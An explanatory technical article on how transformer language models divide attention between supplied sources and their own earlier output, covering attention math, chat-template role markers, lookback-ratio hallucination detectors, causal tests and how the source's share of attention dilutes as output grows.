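# How language models divide attention between their own earlier text and the sources they are given

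## What a transformer reads when it writes

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes each token from everything before it, including any part of the answer it has already written. A model summarising a document therefore works from both source material and its own text. Source material is anything people or programs supply, such as user messages, documents, retrieved passages, images and tool results. Own text is anything the model generated earlier, in the current output or in previous replies.

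How a model divides attention between its own text and its source matters because its own text can be wrong. Suppose a user gives a model a 2,000-token report and asks for a long summary. The report gives March as the month a factory closed, but the model writes May early in the summary. When the model mentions the closure again a few hundred tokens later, both months are in its context. Which one it repeats depends on how it uses the two texts, and it uses earlier text mainly through an operation called attention.

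### One sequence, one token longer each time

The model's input is a single list of tokens. At the start of the example, the list holds the report, the user's request and a few formatting tokens. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one and adds it to the end of the list. The model then runs again on the longer list. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, describes generation this way, with earlier output serving as additional input. At the 500th token of the summary, the list is about 2,500 tokens long, and the model has written a fifth of it.

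The model first uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector, called its embedding. The table has one entry per distinct token, so "March" in the report and "March" in the summary start from the same vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the 2017 decoder and 96 in GPT-3. The vector at each token position, as it moves through the stack, is called the hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) instead calls it the residual stream, because each layer adds its result to the vector, so the hidden state at any layer is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers below have added. The model uses the last token's hidden state after the final layer to compute the probabilities for the next token.

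Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Information from the report can therefore reach the summary only through attention.

### Queries, keys and the softmax

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight of them in the 2017 model. Every head has its own learned matrices, with which it turns each token's hidden state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. For the newest token, at position *t*, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token *j* up to and including *t*:

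$$s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{t,i}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v_j$$

The score *s* is the attention logit. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the logits into attention weights *a*, which are never negative and always sum to 1. The head's output *o* is the average of the value vectors, weighted by *a*. Another matrix maps *o* back to the width of the hidden state, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state. The divisor contains *d<sub>k</sub>*, the number of entries in each query or key vector. Dot products grow with that number, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, explains that large ones would push the softmax early in training towards putting nearly all the weight on one token.

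Suppose a head can attend to only three tokens, two from the report with logits 2 and 0 and one from the summary with logit 2. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 7.39, so the weights are 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. A segment's attention share is the sum of its tokens' weights, here 0.53 for the source (the report) and 0.47 for the model's own text (the summary). Because the weights must sum to 1, raising one token's logit lowers the weight of every other token in both the report and the summary.

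The sums run only up to *t* because the causal mask sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Each token can therefore draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the running example, the hidden states of the report's tokens contain nothing from the summary and do not change as the model writes it. The hidden states of the summary's tokens draw on both the report and the summary up to that point. Source tokens can draw on the model's own text only if they arrive after it, as those in a second user message or a tool result do.

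The original transformer attended separately to its source and to its own earlier text. Vaswani and colleagues built it for translation, with an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that wrote the translation. Each decoder layer had one attention operation over the translation so far and another over the encoder's output. Each operation had its own softmax, so the weights on the source sentence summed to 1 however long the translation grew. Elhage and colleagues note that many modern language models have dropped the encoder. These decoder-only models put the source and the model's own text in one sequence under one softmax, so more attention to one means less to the other.

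### No field for authorship

The formulas above have no term for who wrote a token. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that in the standard design, the embeddings carry a token's content and position, and the attention layers process them all alike. A model can tell its own text from the source only by content, position and the chat template's role markers.

A chat template sets how software turns a conversation into the token list. In the Llama 3 template that Wu and colleagues reproduce, every message opens with a short header naming a role (system, user or assistant) and closes with an end-of-turn marker. The last header names the assistant, and the model's output begins right after it. About four marker tokens therefore surround the 2,000 tokens of the report. Once the model has written 900 tokens of the summary, the nearest token that labels the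 text as the assistant's is 900 tokens back. Wu and colleagues expected the signal from these few markers to fade over long contexts, such as when summarizing a novel. They argued for this but did not measure it.

The markers are learned conventions. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, says, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". Two models fine-tuned from the same Mistral-7B base use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the software leaves out the assistant header at the end of the prompt, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that the same logical role corresponds to entirely different token sequences in different model families.

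A model can also use content to infer whose text it is reading. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes content-based role tracking, which relies on the style and meaning of a message, from structure-based tracking, which relies on the tokens around it. A short instruction is probably the user's, and a block of structured data probably came from a tool. Content-based tracking would work equally well without any role markers, but it is a guess, and a poor one in the running example because a good summary reads much like the report it condenses. Structure-based tracking can also fail, for instance when a model relies on the nearest text that resembles a role marker but isn't one.

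Some researchers have proposed adding the missing field. Wu and colleagues add a learned vector to every token's embedding, with different vectors for system instructions, user instructions, third-party data and the model's own output. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of passive data by a fixed amount, so the same word has different vectors in an instruction and in a document. Both are security proposals, meant mainly to stop models from obeying instructions hidden in documents. In tests on Llama-2-13B, the vectors of Wu and colleagues raised average resistance to such attacks by up to 15.75%, which suggests that labeling every token can help where markers fall short. But the tests used single-turn chats and measured obedience to planted instructions, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model handles its own earlier text. The usual design has not changed. *Where Is the "Self"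 of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes a context in which every entry has the same token form and only the role header differs.

A message's role label usually matches who wrote it. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) assigns the model's prior outputs, reasoning and chosen actions to the assistant role, and outside input and tool results to the user and tool roles. But software sets the label, so it can differ from the actual author. In prefilling, a developer writes the opening of the assistant's message and the model continues it, so the assistant's turn includes words the model didn't generate. Claude models from version 4.6 on reject a prefilled final turn, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*; Hugging Face's library supports prefilling. The reverse can happen when a session grows too long to fit in the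 context. In the simple method Anthropic recommends for compacting a conversation in the developer's own software, a summary replaces the earlier turns and goes back to the model in a user message. If the model wrote that summary, its own text is now labeled as the user's.

### Three settings

The task determines how much of its own text a model reads and where that text sits in the context. The simplest case is one long output, such as a summary. The source material comes first, the model's own text follows, and only the model's text grows.

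Many current models write out intermediate steps before they reply, which puts more of their own text between the source and the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose prompt format OpenAI documents in full, write their reasoning into an "analysis" channel and the reply into a "final" channel, both under the assistant role. If such a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning about the 2,000-token report, it has more of its own text than report text in its context when it starts the summary. As it writes the summary, it can attend to a wrong date in its reasoning in the same way as to the right date in the report.

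In a conversation or an agent run, source text alternates with the model's own text. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reading what they return. User messages and replies accumulate in the context, which can hold up to a million tokens on some Anthropic models. Anthropic says each output becomes part of the input for the next turn. Tool results and documents count towards the same limit. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) lists the model's own reasoning among the material that accumulates in long agent runs. In these settings, the newest text before a reply is often source material, and an old reply may lie between two documents.

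What survives from one turn to the next is partly the developer's decision, and practice differs for reasoning in particular:

- For gpt-oss, OpenAI tells developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to pass it back while a series of tool calls is still running.
- The template of Qwen-3, an open-weight family from Alibaba, searches backwards for the latest user turn that was not a tool result, keeps the reasoning after it and deletes the rest, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains.
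- Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus versions keep the reasoning of all earlier turns by default. Haiku models up to version 4.5 keep only that of the turn in progress.

Two models in the same conversation can therefore have very different amounts of their own text in their context. If a mistake appeared only in the reasoning, one model may still have it in context on the next turn while the other does not.

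### Where attention goes, and what the output depends on

How a model divides attention between the report and the summary it is writing can mean two things. The first is what share of the attention weights falls on each text. This share is not a single number even for one token, because every head in every layer has its own set of weights. The second is how the output depends on each text. Would the next mention of the closure change if the report had said April and the summary so far were the same? Would it change to June if the summary had said June and the report were the same?

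How much attention a token gets can differ from how much it affects the output, and researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's outputs at all. One reason for the difference is that a weight sets how much of a token's value vector the head takes, but that vector may contain little. Heads often put much of their weight on the first token of the sequence, called an attention sink, which contributes hardly any content. Elhage and colleagues, who worked out the mathematics on toy models of at most two layers, stress that which tokens a head draws from is completely separable from what information it moves.

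Another reason is the relay, in which source information reaches the current token indirectly, through later tokens that have absorbed it. By the upper layers, the hidden state at the word "closure" in the summary may already contain the date from the report. A head that puts all its weight on that word has a source share of zero, even though the month it passes on came from the report. The model's own text can also help determine which part of the report a head attends to, because the query comes from the hidden state of the latest token, which in mid-summary is one the model wrote.

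The next token may depend little on either the model's own earlier text or the sources it was given. Part of every prediction comes directly from the current token and what the model learned in training. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which makes "Obama" likely whatever else is in the context.

Reading attention weights requires access to the model's internals, which developers of open-weight models publish but the makers of the largest commercial systems do not. With a closed model, outsiders can still change the report or the conversation history and observe how the output changes. However, they may not see all of the model's own earlier text, since Anthropic's interface returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, while the model continues from the full version.

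## Measuring attention to the source and to the model's own text

Researchers use two measures of how an attention head divides its weight between the source and the model's own text. The attention share is the total weight on each text, while the lookback ratio compares the average weight per token. The same head at the same step can have a high source share and a low lookback ratio, so a claim that a model attends mostly to its source is ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

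### The share and the ratio

Let the source have *N* tokens and the model's own text *M* tokens so far. If *a<sub>t,j</sub>* is the weight a head gives to token *j* at step *t*, the two shares *S* and the lookback ratio *R* are:

$$S_{\text{source}} = \sum_{j \in \text{source}} a_{t,j}, \qquad S_{\text{own}} = \sum_{j \in \text{own}} a_{t,j}, \qquad R = \frac{S_{\text{source}}/N}{S_{\text{source}}/N + S_{\text{own}}/M}$$

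Suppose an attention head puts 0.60 of its weight on 1,000 source tokens and 0.40 on 100 tokens of the model's own text. The source's share is 60%, but the lookback ratio is only about 0.13 because it compares average weights per token. The average is 0.0006 for source tokens and 0.0040, nearly seven times as much, for the model's own tokens, so the ratio is 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.0040).

The source's share of attention depends on how much text the model has written, and the ratio corrects for this. If every token gets the same weight, the ratio is 0.5 at any length, but the share for a 1,000-token source falls from 91% when the model has written 100 tokens to 50% at 1,000 tokens and 25% at 3,000. A falling share may mean only that the output has grown.

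For heads that don't attend uniformly, length can affect the ratio instead. Suppose a head always puts 0.40 of its weight on the last few words of the output and 0.60 on the source. The ratio still rises from 0.13 at 100 output tokens to 0.60 at 1,000, because the same 0.40 is averaged over ten times as many tokens. A rising ratio late in a summary therefore doesn't prove that the head is putting more weight on the source.

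Both numbers also depend on what counts as the source. If 0.45 of the source's 0.60 sits on the first token, which is often an attention sink, the other 999 source tokens hold only 0.15 and their ratio falls to about 0.04. The usual formula includes the first token. *AggTruth* (2025), which proposes a rival measure, objects that the formula also counts the system prompt and the user's question as source, so the ratio may not be robust when the input changes. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) splits the question and the response into four segments, rather than drawing a single boundary, and computes each segment's share of the attention. Published ratios also differ in which text goes in the numerator. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, put the model's own text there, so a high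 value of their ratio means little attention to the source.

*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) computes the lookback ratio in a separate observer model, which reads a source followed by a continuation. The formula works equally well, but "own text" here means only the continuation.

### A detector built from the ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced the ratio in *Lookback Lens* to detect contextual hallucinations, which are statements that the source doesn't support even though it contains the right information. They expected a model to make more of these when it attends less to the source and more to its own text.

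LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions. Each question came with three documents, with the answer in the middle one. GPT-4o judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct, and marked the unsupported phrases in the rest. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's judgments on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers.

The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every generated token yields 1,024 lookback ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on the 1,024 averages. This is a linear classifier that learns one coefficient per head and outputs the probability that the stretch is faithful to the source. They did this for two kinds of stretches:

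- **Predefined spans** follow GPT-4o's annotations, so each one is either entirely faithful or entirely hallucinated.
- **Sliding windows** are eight tokens long and count as hallucinated if they overlap any marked phrase. A detector that runs during generation has to work this way, because nobody has marked the phrases yet.

They compared the detector with classifiers that read the model's hidden states and with entailment models, which judge from the text alone whether a source supports a statement. The scores below are AUROCs, the percent chance that a detector ranks a random faithful stretch above a random hallucinated one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The first number in each cell is for training on questions and the second is for training on summaries. "Other task" means the detector was tested on the task it wasn't trained on.

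| Detector | Spans, same task | Spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, all heads | 91.2 / 88.8 | 85.3 / 82.0 | 87.1 / 85.3 | 66.1 / 66.0 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 91.4 / 83.3 | 83.6 / 84.7 | 97.3 / 95.2 | 57.7 / 58.8 |
| Entailment model, same training data | – | 55.1 / 71.0 | – | 53.0 / 64.9 |

A stronger entailment model, trained on about 731,000 examples, scored 76.6 on spans from summaries and 58.6 on spans from answers. On windows, it scored 57.1 for summaries and 61.8 for answers.

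Classifiers that use lookback ratios do about as well on predefined spans as those that use hidden states. On windows, the hidden-state classifiers score about ten points higher when tested on the same task, but seven or eight points lower when tested on a different one. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. But the hidden-state classifiers also did well on held-out examples of the same task, so they had learned something real about that task that didn't carry over to the other. The lookback-ratio classifiers transferred better, though their score of 66 is modest for a detector meant to run during generation.

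The higher scores on predefined spans may be partly an artifact of how the spans were defined. Hallucinated spans were the marked phrases and names, while faithful spans were everything before the first marked phrase, everything after the last one, or a whole correct response. The two classes therefore probably differed in length and position as well as in faithfulness, and the ratio can vary with position. Using windows of equal length removes the difference in length. Windows are also inherently harder to classify, because one window can contain both faithful and hallucinated words.

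The labels don't record where an error came from. If the model dates the factory closure to May and repeats that date 300 tokens later, the labels mark both mentions as unsupported by the report. The detector can therefore show that a pattern of attention is correlated with errors, but not that the model's own earlier text caused them.

### Transfer to 13B and guided decoding

Chuang and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on the 7B model would work on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads. Because the two models' heads don't correspond one to one, they ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression that reconstructs the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's. They could then apply the 7B detector to the 13B model without retraining it. On predefined spans, it scored 73.5 when trained on questions and tested on summaries, and 78.2 the other way round. A detector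 trained directly on the 13B model scored 84.0 and 84.3 in the same tests. On windows, the two detectors scored less than two points apart, but neither exceeded 61 across tasks.

The detector was also used to choose between possible continuations, to help reduce hallucinations. The model samples eight candidate chunks of eight tokens each, and the detector scores each chunk from its average lookback ratios. The highest-scoring chunk is added to the output, and the process repeats. The detector can't choose between single tokens because all candidates for the next token share the same attention weights.

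They trained the detector on the first set of news summaries and tested it on 1,000 articles from XSum, another news dataset. GPT-4o judged 49.0% of the summaries correct with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and 58.6% with the detector. One greedy summary said Beyoncé had earned an estimated $100m, a figure that wasn't in the article. The detector gave a chunk with this figure a score of 0.05, and the process kept a chunk that scored 0.94 instead.

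When classifiers on hidden states chose among eight candidates in the same way, only 47.5% to 48.9% of the summaries were correct. The XSum gain therefore seems to come from the lookback ratios, not just from sampling several candidates. The large entailment model did as well as the lookback ratios, at 59.0%, without using attention.

The evidence is weaker for question answering. Guided decoding raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.2%, compared with 73.0% to 73.9% for the hidden-state classifiers. With the 13B model, the transferred detector raised XSum accuracy from 52.9% to 56.1%. But a detector moved to both a new model and a new task gave no improvement, scoring 73.7% on question answering against 74.0% for greedy decoding.

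Guided decoding selects among text the model has already produced and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Its success therefore doesn't show that forcing a model to attend more to the source would make it more accurate.

### More lookback does not always mean more truth

The classifier has positive coefficients for some heads and negative coefficients for others, so a higher ratio does not always raise the predicted probability that the text is faithful. More attention to the source raises that probability for heads with positive coefficients, while more attention to the model's own text raises it for heads with negative coefficients.

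Chuang and colleagues retrained the detector on small groups of heads to see how much those with positive and negative coefficients each contribute. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, the detector scored 75.4 with the 100 most positive heads and 74.4 with the 100 most negative. With the 100 heads that had the largest coefficients of either sign, it scored 82.8, close to the 85.3 it scored with all 1,024. Training on summaries and testing on questions gave the same pattern, with scores of 74.4, 73.0 and 81.1 for the three groups.

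They suggest that positive heads ground the output in the source, while negative heads keep it consistent with what the model has already written. If so, a model needs to read its own text to get its answer right. For example, a model that has written "the plant" in a summary must keep track of which factory it means. But they did not test this idea, and the signs of the coefficients alone are weak evidence for it. The regression uses 1,024 features that vary together, so a head can get a negative coefficient because it corrects for another head, even if more lookback in that head alone would go with more accurate text. They did plot the ratios for one answer with a hallucinated phrase. During that phrase, the top positive heads attended less to the source, and the negative heads attended slightly more to the source and slightly less to the model's own text.

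The useful heads are also spread through the model. Layers 13 to 20 were the most informative, but no block of four layers matched the full set. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) lists the need for every head in every layer as the method's main limitation. The best scores do require all the heads, but about a tenth of them recover most of the performance. Averaging the ratio over all heads would mix groups that predict faithfulness in opposite directions.

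### How the measure has fared since 2024

Later papers still use the lookback ratio as a standard baseline. *AggTruth* objected to the formula but called the detector based on it the state of the art for scoring windows during generation. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) introduced a more general detector, a neural network that treats tokens as points in a graph and attention weights as the links between them. The paper proved that this network can approximate the lookback ratio as closely as desired for texts of bounded length, so the ratio is one of many patterns the network could learn.

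The main setback is that classifiers based on lookback ratios transfer poorly between models. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on five open-weight models and tested them on a sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The six were two Llama-2, two Mistral and two Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising news, answering questions from passages and describing businesses from structured records. A classifier on lookback ratios scored an average of 51.5, barely better than guessing. Matching heads with similar average ratios raised this to 57.1, still below the 59.8 of a baseline that used only the probability the model had given each token.

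A head's number has no fixed meaning, because reordering the heads in a layer, together with the matching parts of the output matrix, leaves the model's computation unchanged. Two models can therefore have similar heads in different places. In an example from Bar-Shalom and colleagues, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both wrote that a restaurant opened from Monday through Sunday, although it closes on Mondays. At the word "Sunday", the head-by-head correlation between their lookback ratios was 0.04. Across 104 hallucinated words that the two models shared, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19. The earlier transfer from 7B to 13B worked, but it was between two models of one family and used a map fitted on shared text.

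The LEMON detector, whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer, reached 69.4 on unseen models. It still reached 65.6 without token probabilities as an extra input, so attention carries a signal of errors that different models share. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues supplied labeled examples from the model under test, a classifier on plain lookback ratios did about as well as one on LEMON's learned features, except with only ten examples, when it scored 2.2 points lower. The ratio is still informative within a model, as long as someone labels that model's outputs first.

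It is less clear that the signal reflects neglect of the source. LEMON also scored 67.7 on questions that models answered without a source document, against 53.8 for token probabilities. Attention-based detectors may therefore partly be detecting unreliable generation in general. The labels are also imperfect, because an automatic judge annotated the outputs of three of the six models and tended to flag supported statements as hallucinations.

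In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Chuang (2026) presents the 2024 results again and argues that detection alone is not enough. Even if a model hallucinates only 1% of the time, people have to check everything it writes, and a warning doesn't tell them which passage to check it against. He also writes that models hallucinate about their context because attention fails to weight and integrate it properly, but a detector's score can't establish this causal claim.

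### Whether attention explains the output

Researchers debated such causal readings well before the lookback ratio existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers and question-answering models, mostly recurrent networks with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. The agreement was often weak. They also found very different sets of attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which makes it hard to call the original weights the reason for the prediction.

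Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the second test was too easy to pass. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one input at a time while keeping the rest of the model fixed, even though the model had learned both together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They found such models, but the altered weights were less useful than the original ones when transferred to a simpler classifier. They also argued that one explanation can be valid even if others exist. On some datasets, a model with uniform attention did about as well as the original, so the learned weights could explain little about the predictions there.

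The dispute doesn't rule out attention weights as evidence, provided that someone tests them. Interpreting them requires more caution in a large language model than in those classifiers, because the model has a thousand or more heads instead of one attention layer, and source information can be relayed through the model's own tokens.

One known problem, that a token with a large weight may have a value vector that adds little, has a partial correction. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length, or norm, of each weighted and transformed value vector:

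$$c_{t,j} = \lVert a_{t,j}\, v_j W_O \rVert$$

Here *W<sub>O</sub>* is the head's part of the output matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT, an earlier transformer, special tokens with large attention weights often had small norms and so contributed little.

In the example above, suppose the first token's transformed vector has a norm of 0.1 and every other token's has a norm of 1. The source then contributes 0.045 from the first token and 0.15 from the rest, while the model's own text contributes 0.40. By this measure, the source's share falls from 60% to about 33%.

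Binkowski and colleagues found a related pattern in open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Their hallucination detector uses only the amount of attention that the most-attended tokens receive, but it relied most on layers where those tokens also had large output norms. They note that the match does not hold in every layer and does not establish causality. Norms are also limited as a measure, because two long vectors can cancel out and the formula covers only one layer at a time. Methods such as layerwise relevance propagation and path decomposition follow contributions through many layers.

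### Testing what the output depends on

A causal test changes something and checks whether the output changes. Three kinds are relevant here, and each applies to the factory example.

Masking blocks attention from the current token to chosen earlier tokens, just as the causal mask blocks attention to later ones. Suppose a researcher masks the report when the model is about to mention the closure again. If the model still writes March, it didn't need to attend to the report at that step. It may still have got the date from the report through a relay, a token in between that had already picked up the date. Masking the report from every later token would cut off the relay too, but it would put the model in a situation unlike any in its training, so a failure might have other causes.

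Patching copies an internal result from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on the original report and on a copy with the date changed to April, then copies one head's output from the second run into the first. If the model now writes April, that head's output can carry the date. Patching can locate the route that information takes, which attention weights can only suggest. The model may also have a backup route, so removing this one might not change the answer.

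Replacing text in either the report or the summary so far measures that text's total effect through all routes, including relays. This is also the only one of the three tests that works on closed models.

Chuang uses a form of text replacement in SelfCite, a method for teaching models to cite their sources. After the model writes a statement with a citation, the software measures how likely the model is to write the same statement without the cited sentences, and then with only those sentences as the source. In his example, a model explains why cacti have spines. The probability of its statement falls from 0.97 to 0.01 without the cited sentences, and is 0.98 with only those sentences. The model therefore depended on them, regardless of how much attention it gave them.

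Using these changes in probability as a training signal improved citation scores by up to 5.3 points on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of citations in long documents. Chuang cautions that the sentences a model relied on may not be the ones that best support its statement, although the two sets overlapped enough for the training to help.

Removing source text can also fail to show that the model relied on the source at an earlier step. If the model's summary already says that the factory closed in March, the model can repeat the date from the summary after the report is removed. The date's probability would hardly fall, even though the date first came from the report. To separate direct use of the report from use through the summary, a researcher has to change the earlier sentence as well.

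## How the source's share shrinks as the output grows

A source stays the same length while the model's own text grows, so the source's share of attention tends to fall over a long output. This is called dilution. How fast the share falls depends on how strongly a head favours particular source tokens, and how much the fall matters depends partly on relays.

### Equal logits

The simplest case is a head that gives every token the same logit *s*. With *P* source tokens and *t* tokens of the model's own text, the source's share is

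$$S_{\text{source}} = \frac{P e^{s}}{P e^{s} + t e^{s}} = \frac{P}{P+t}$$

For the 2,000-token factory report, the share is 80% when the model has written 500 tokens, 50% at 2,000 and 10% at 18,000, a length that a long reasoning trace can reach. Once the output is much longer than the source, doubling the output roughly halves the source's share.

Most trained heads don't spread their attention uniformly. If the exponentiated logit of a source token is on average *r* times that of one of the model's own tokens, the source's share is *rP*/(*rP* + *t*). With *r* = 5, the report still gets 36% of the attention at 18,000 tokens. For a head that favours nearby tokens, *r* is below 1 and the share falls sooner. *LaPA²* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the share shrinks at least as fast as 1/length if *r* stays below some fixed limit, so a constant preference for the source delays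 the decline but doesn't stop it.

They also measured the decline in three methods for controlling the output of GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model. Each method sets the sentiment or topic by putting a prefix before the prompt, either a short instruction, such as "Very positive:", or a set of learned vectors. The prefix's share of attention fell steadily as the output grew, closely following the curve *C*/(*t* + *D*), where *D* accounts for the fixed length of the prefix and prompt.

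The prefix's control over the output also weakened, but unevenly. With Air-Decoding, the most accurate of the three methods, 512-token outputs scored 92% for the requested sentiment in their first half and 75% in their second. With the simplest method, which only adds the prefix, topic accuracy was 71% for 64-token outputs and 70% for 512-token outputs. The model's behaviour can therefore stay almost the same even when the prefix's share of attention falls sharply.

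### Heads that pick out a few tokens

When a summary comes to the factory closure, the useful head is one that finds the few report tokens that give the date. Suppose *k* relevant tokens each have a logit that is Δ higher than those of *n* competing tokens. Their combined share is

$$A = \frac{k e^{\Delta}}{k e^{\Delta} + n}$$

With ten relevant tokens and a lead of 8, the first term is about 29,800. The ten tokens hold about 94% of the attention against 2,000 competitors, 91% against 3,000 and 23% against 100,000. To keep their share at 94% as competitors increase 50-fold, from 2,000 to 100,000, the lead would have to rise by ln 50, or about 3.9. The lead must therefore grow with the logarithm of the length to keep the share constant. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) both derive this requirement.

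A 1,000-token summary of the report adds only 1,000 competing tokens, which lowers this head's attention to the report's ten tokens about the closure by about three percentage points. Dilution by ordinary words is therefore a poor explanation for a wrong date a few hundred tokens into a summary, at least for heads this selective. Summary tokens that score as high as the report's ten reduce their share far more. If the summary already contains ten tokens about the closure with the same lead of 8, like those giving the date as May in the factory example, the share of the report's ten tokens drops to 48%.

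In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed dilution of selective attention in a working model. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, to identify which document in a collection answers a query. The training collections held 256 documents, and the test collections held up to 10,000, or about a million tokens. On web search questions, the model identified the right document 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000.

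As the collection grew, the right document's contribution to the attention output of layer 19 fell from 91% to 1%, while the overall size of that output barely changed. Individual heads became less reliable, but they still gave the right document the highest logit more often than the model named it, so much of the failure came from the number of competing documents. All the added text was source material. The same arithmetic applies to the model's own text, though only an extremely long output would add a million tokens.

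### What remains of the prompt in the hidden state

Attention shares can't show how much influence the source still has, because they leave out source information relayed through later tokens. Xiang, an independent researcher, measured that influence in the hidden states in an October 2026 preprint, *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*.

Xiang runs a model on two different prompts, each followed by the same text, and compares the two runs' hidden states at the same token and layer. Because the following text is identical, any difference must come from the prompts. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset. If the model wrote freely, the two prompts would lead to different texts, which would also make the hidden states differ. Feeding a model fixed text in place of its own samples is called teacher forcing.

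Xiang used 400 pairs of prompts, most about 30 tokens long, divided equally into four types: pairs that differed in one word, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, and unrelated sentences. Eight Wikipedia passages followed each pair in turn. Xiang averaged the offset over windows of 16 tokens and kept the part common to all eight passages. The models came from two open-weight families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout training.

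The offset shrank approximately as a power of the number of tokens since the prompt:

$$\delta(t) \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

When the exponent α is 1, the offset halves each time the following text doubles in length, which matches the rate at which a uniform head's share falls in a long output. With an exponent of 0.6, about 66% of the offset remains after each doubling, and with 0.35, about 78% does. The table gives the exponents averaged over the four kinds of prompt pair. The first number in each cell is for the model with random weights, before training, and the second is for the trained model.

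| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 / 0.97 | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.36 / 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 / 0.87 | 0.50 / 0.71 | 0.33 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.37 / 0.69 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – / 0.95 | – / 0.61 | – / 0.55 |

Beyond the first layers, the exponent is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, so training makes the prompt's trace fade faster. A bigger difference between the two prompts makes the initial offset larger but hardly affects how fast it shrinks. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a one-word change, though it was lower for paraphrases, at 0.59.

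The power law is only approximate. In most layers of the trained Qwen models, the decay slowed between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. Xiang traced the slowdown in the first layer of the 0.5B model to attention that swings about 30% above and below the 1/*t* trend as the distance grows.

The conditions of this experiment also differed from those of summarising a report. The prompts were very short, the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the models had been instruction-tuned. The Wikipedia passages had nothing to do with the prompts, so they were of little use to the models. In a summary, almost every sentence depends on the source, and a selective head can find the relevant passage again whenever it is needed. The exponents may therefore overstate how fast a model loses track of a document it is working on.

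### The theorem and its limits

Xiang also proves an upper limit on the offset. For a prompt of *P* tokens and a model with *L* layers,

$$\delta_L(t) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where *C* depends on the model but not on *P* or *t*. The proof has three steps:

1. The model's normalisation layers keep every logit between some −*B* and *B*. No token can then get more than *e*<sup>2*B*</sup>/*n* of a head's attention when the head sees *n* tokens, so the prompt's share is at most *Pe*<sup>2*B*</sup>/(*P* + *t*). This is dilution with a worst-case preference for the prompt.
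2. The offset at a token in any layer has three possible sources. The token may already carry an offset from the layer below, it may attend to the prompt directly, or it may attend to earlier tokens in the following text that carry an offset themselves. The last of these is the relay.
3. In the first layer there is no relay, and the offset falls as 1/*t*. The average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/*t* is roughly (ln *t*)/*t*, so relaying through one more layer adds at most one factor of ln *t*.

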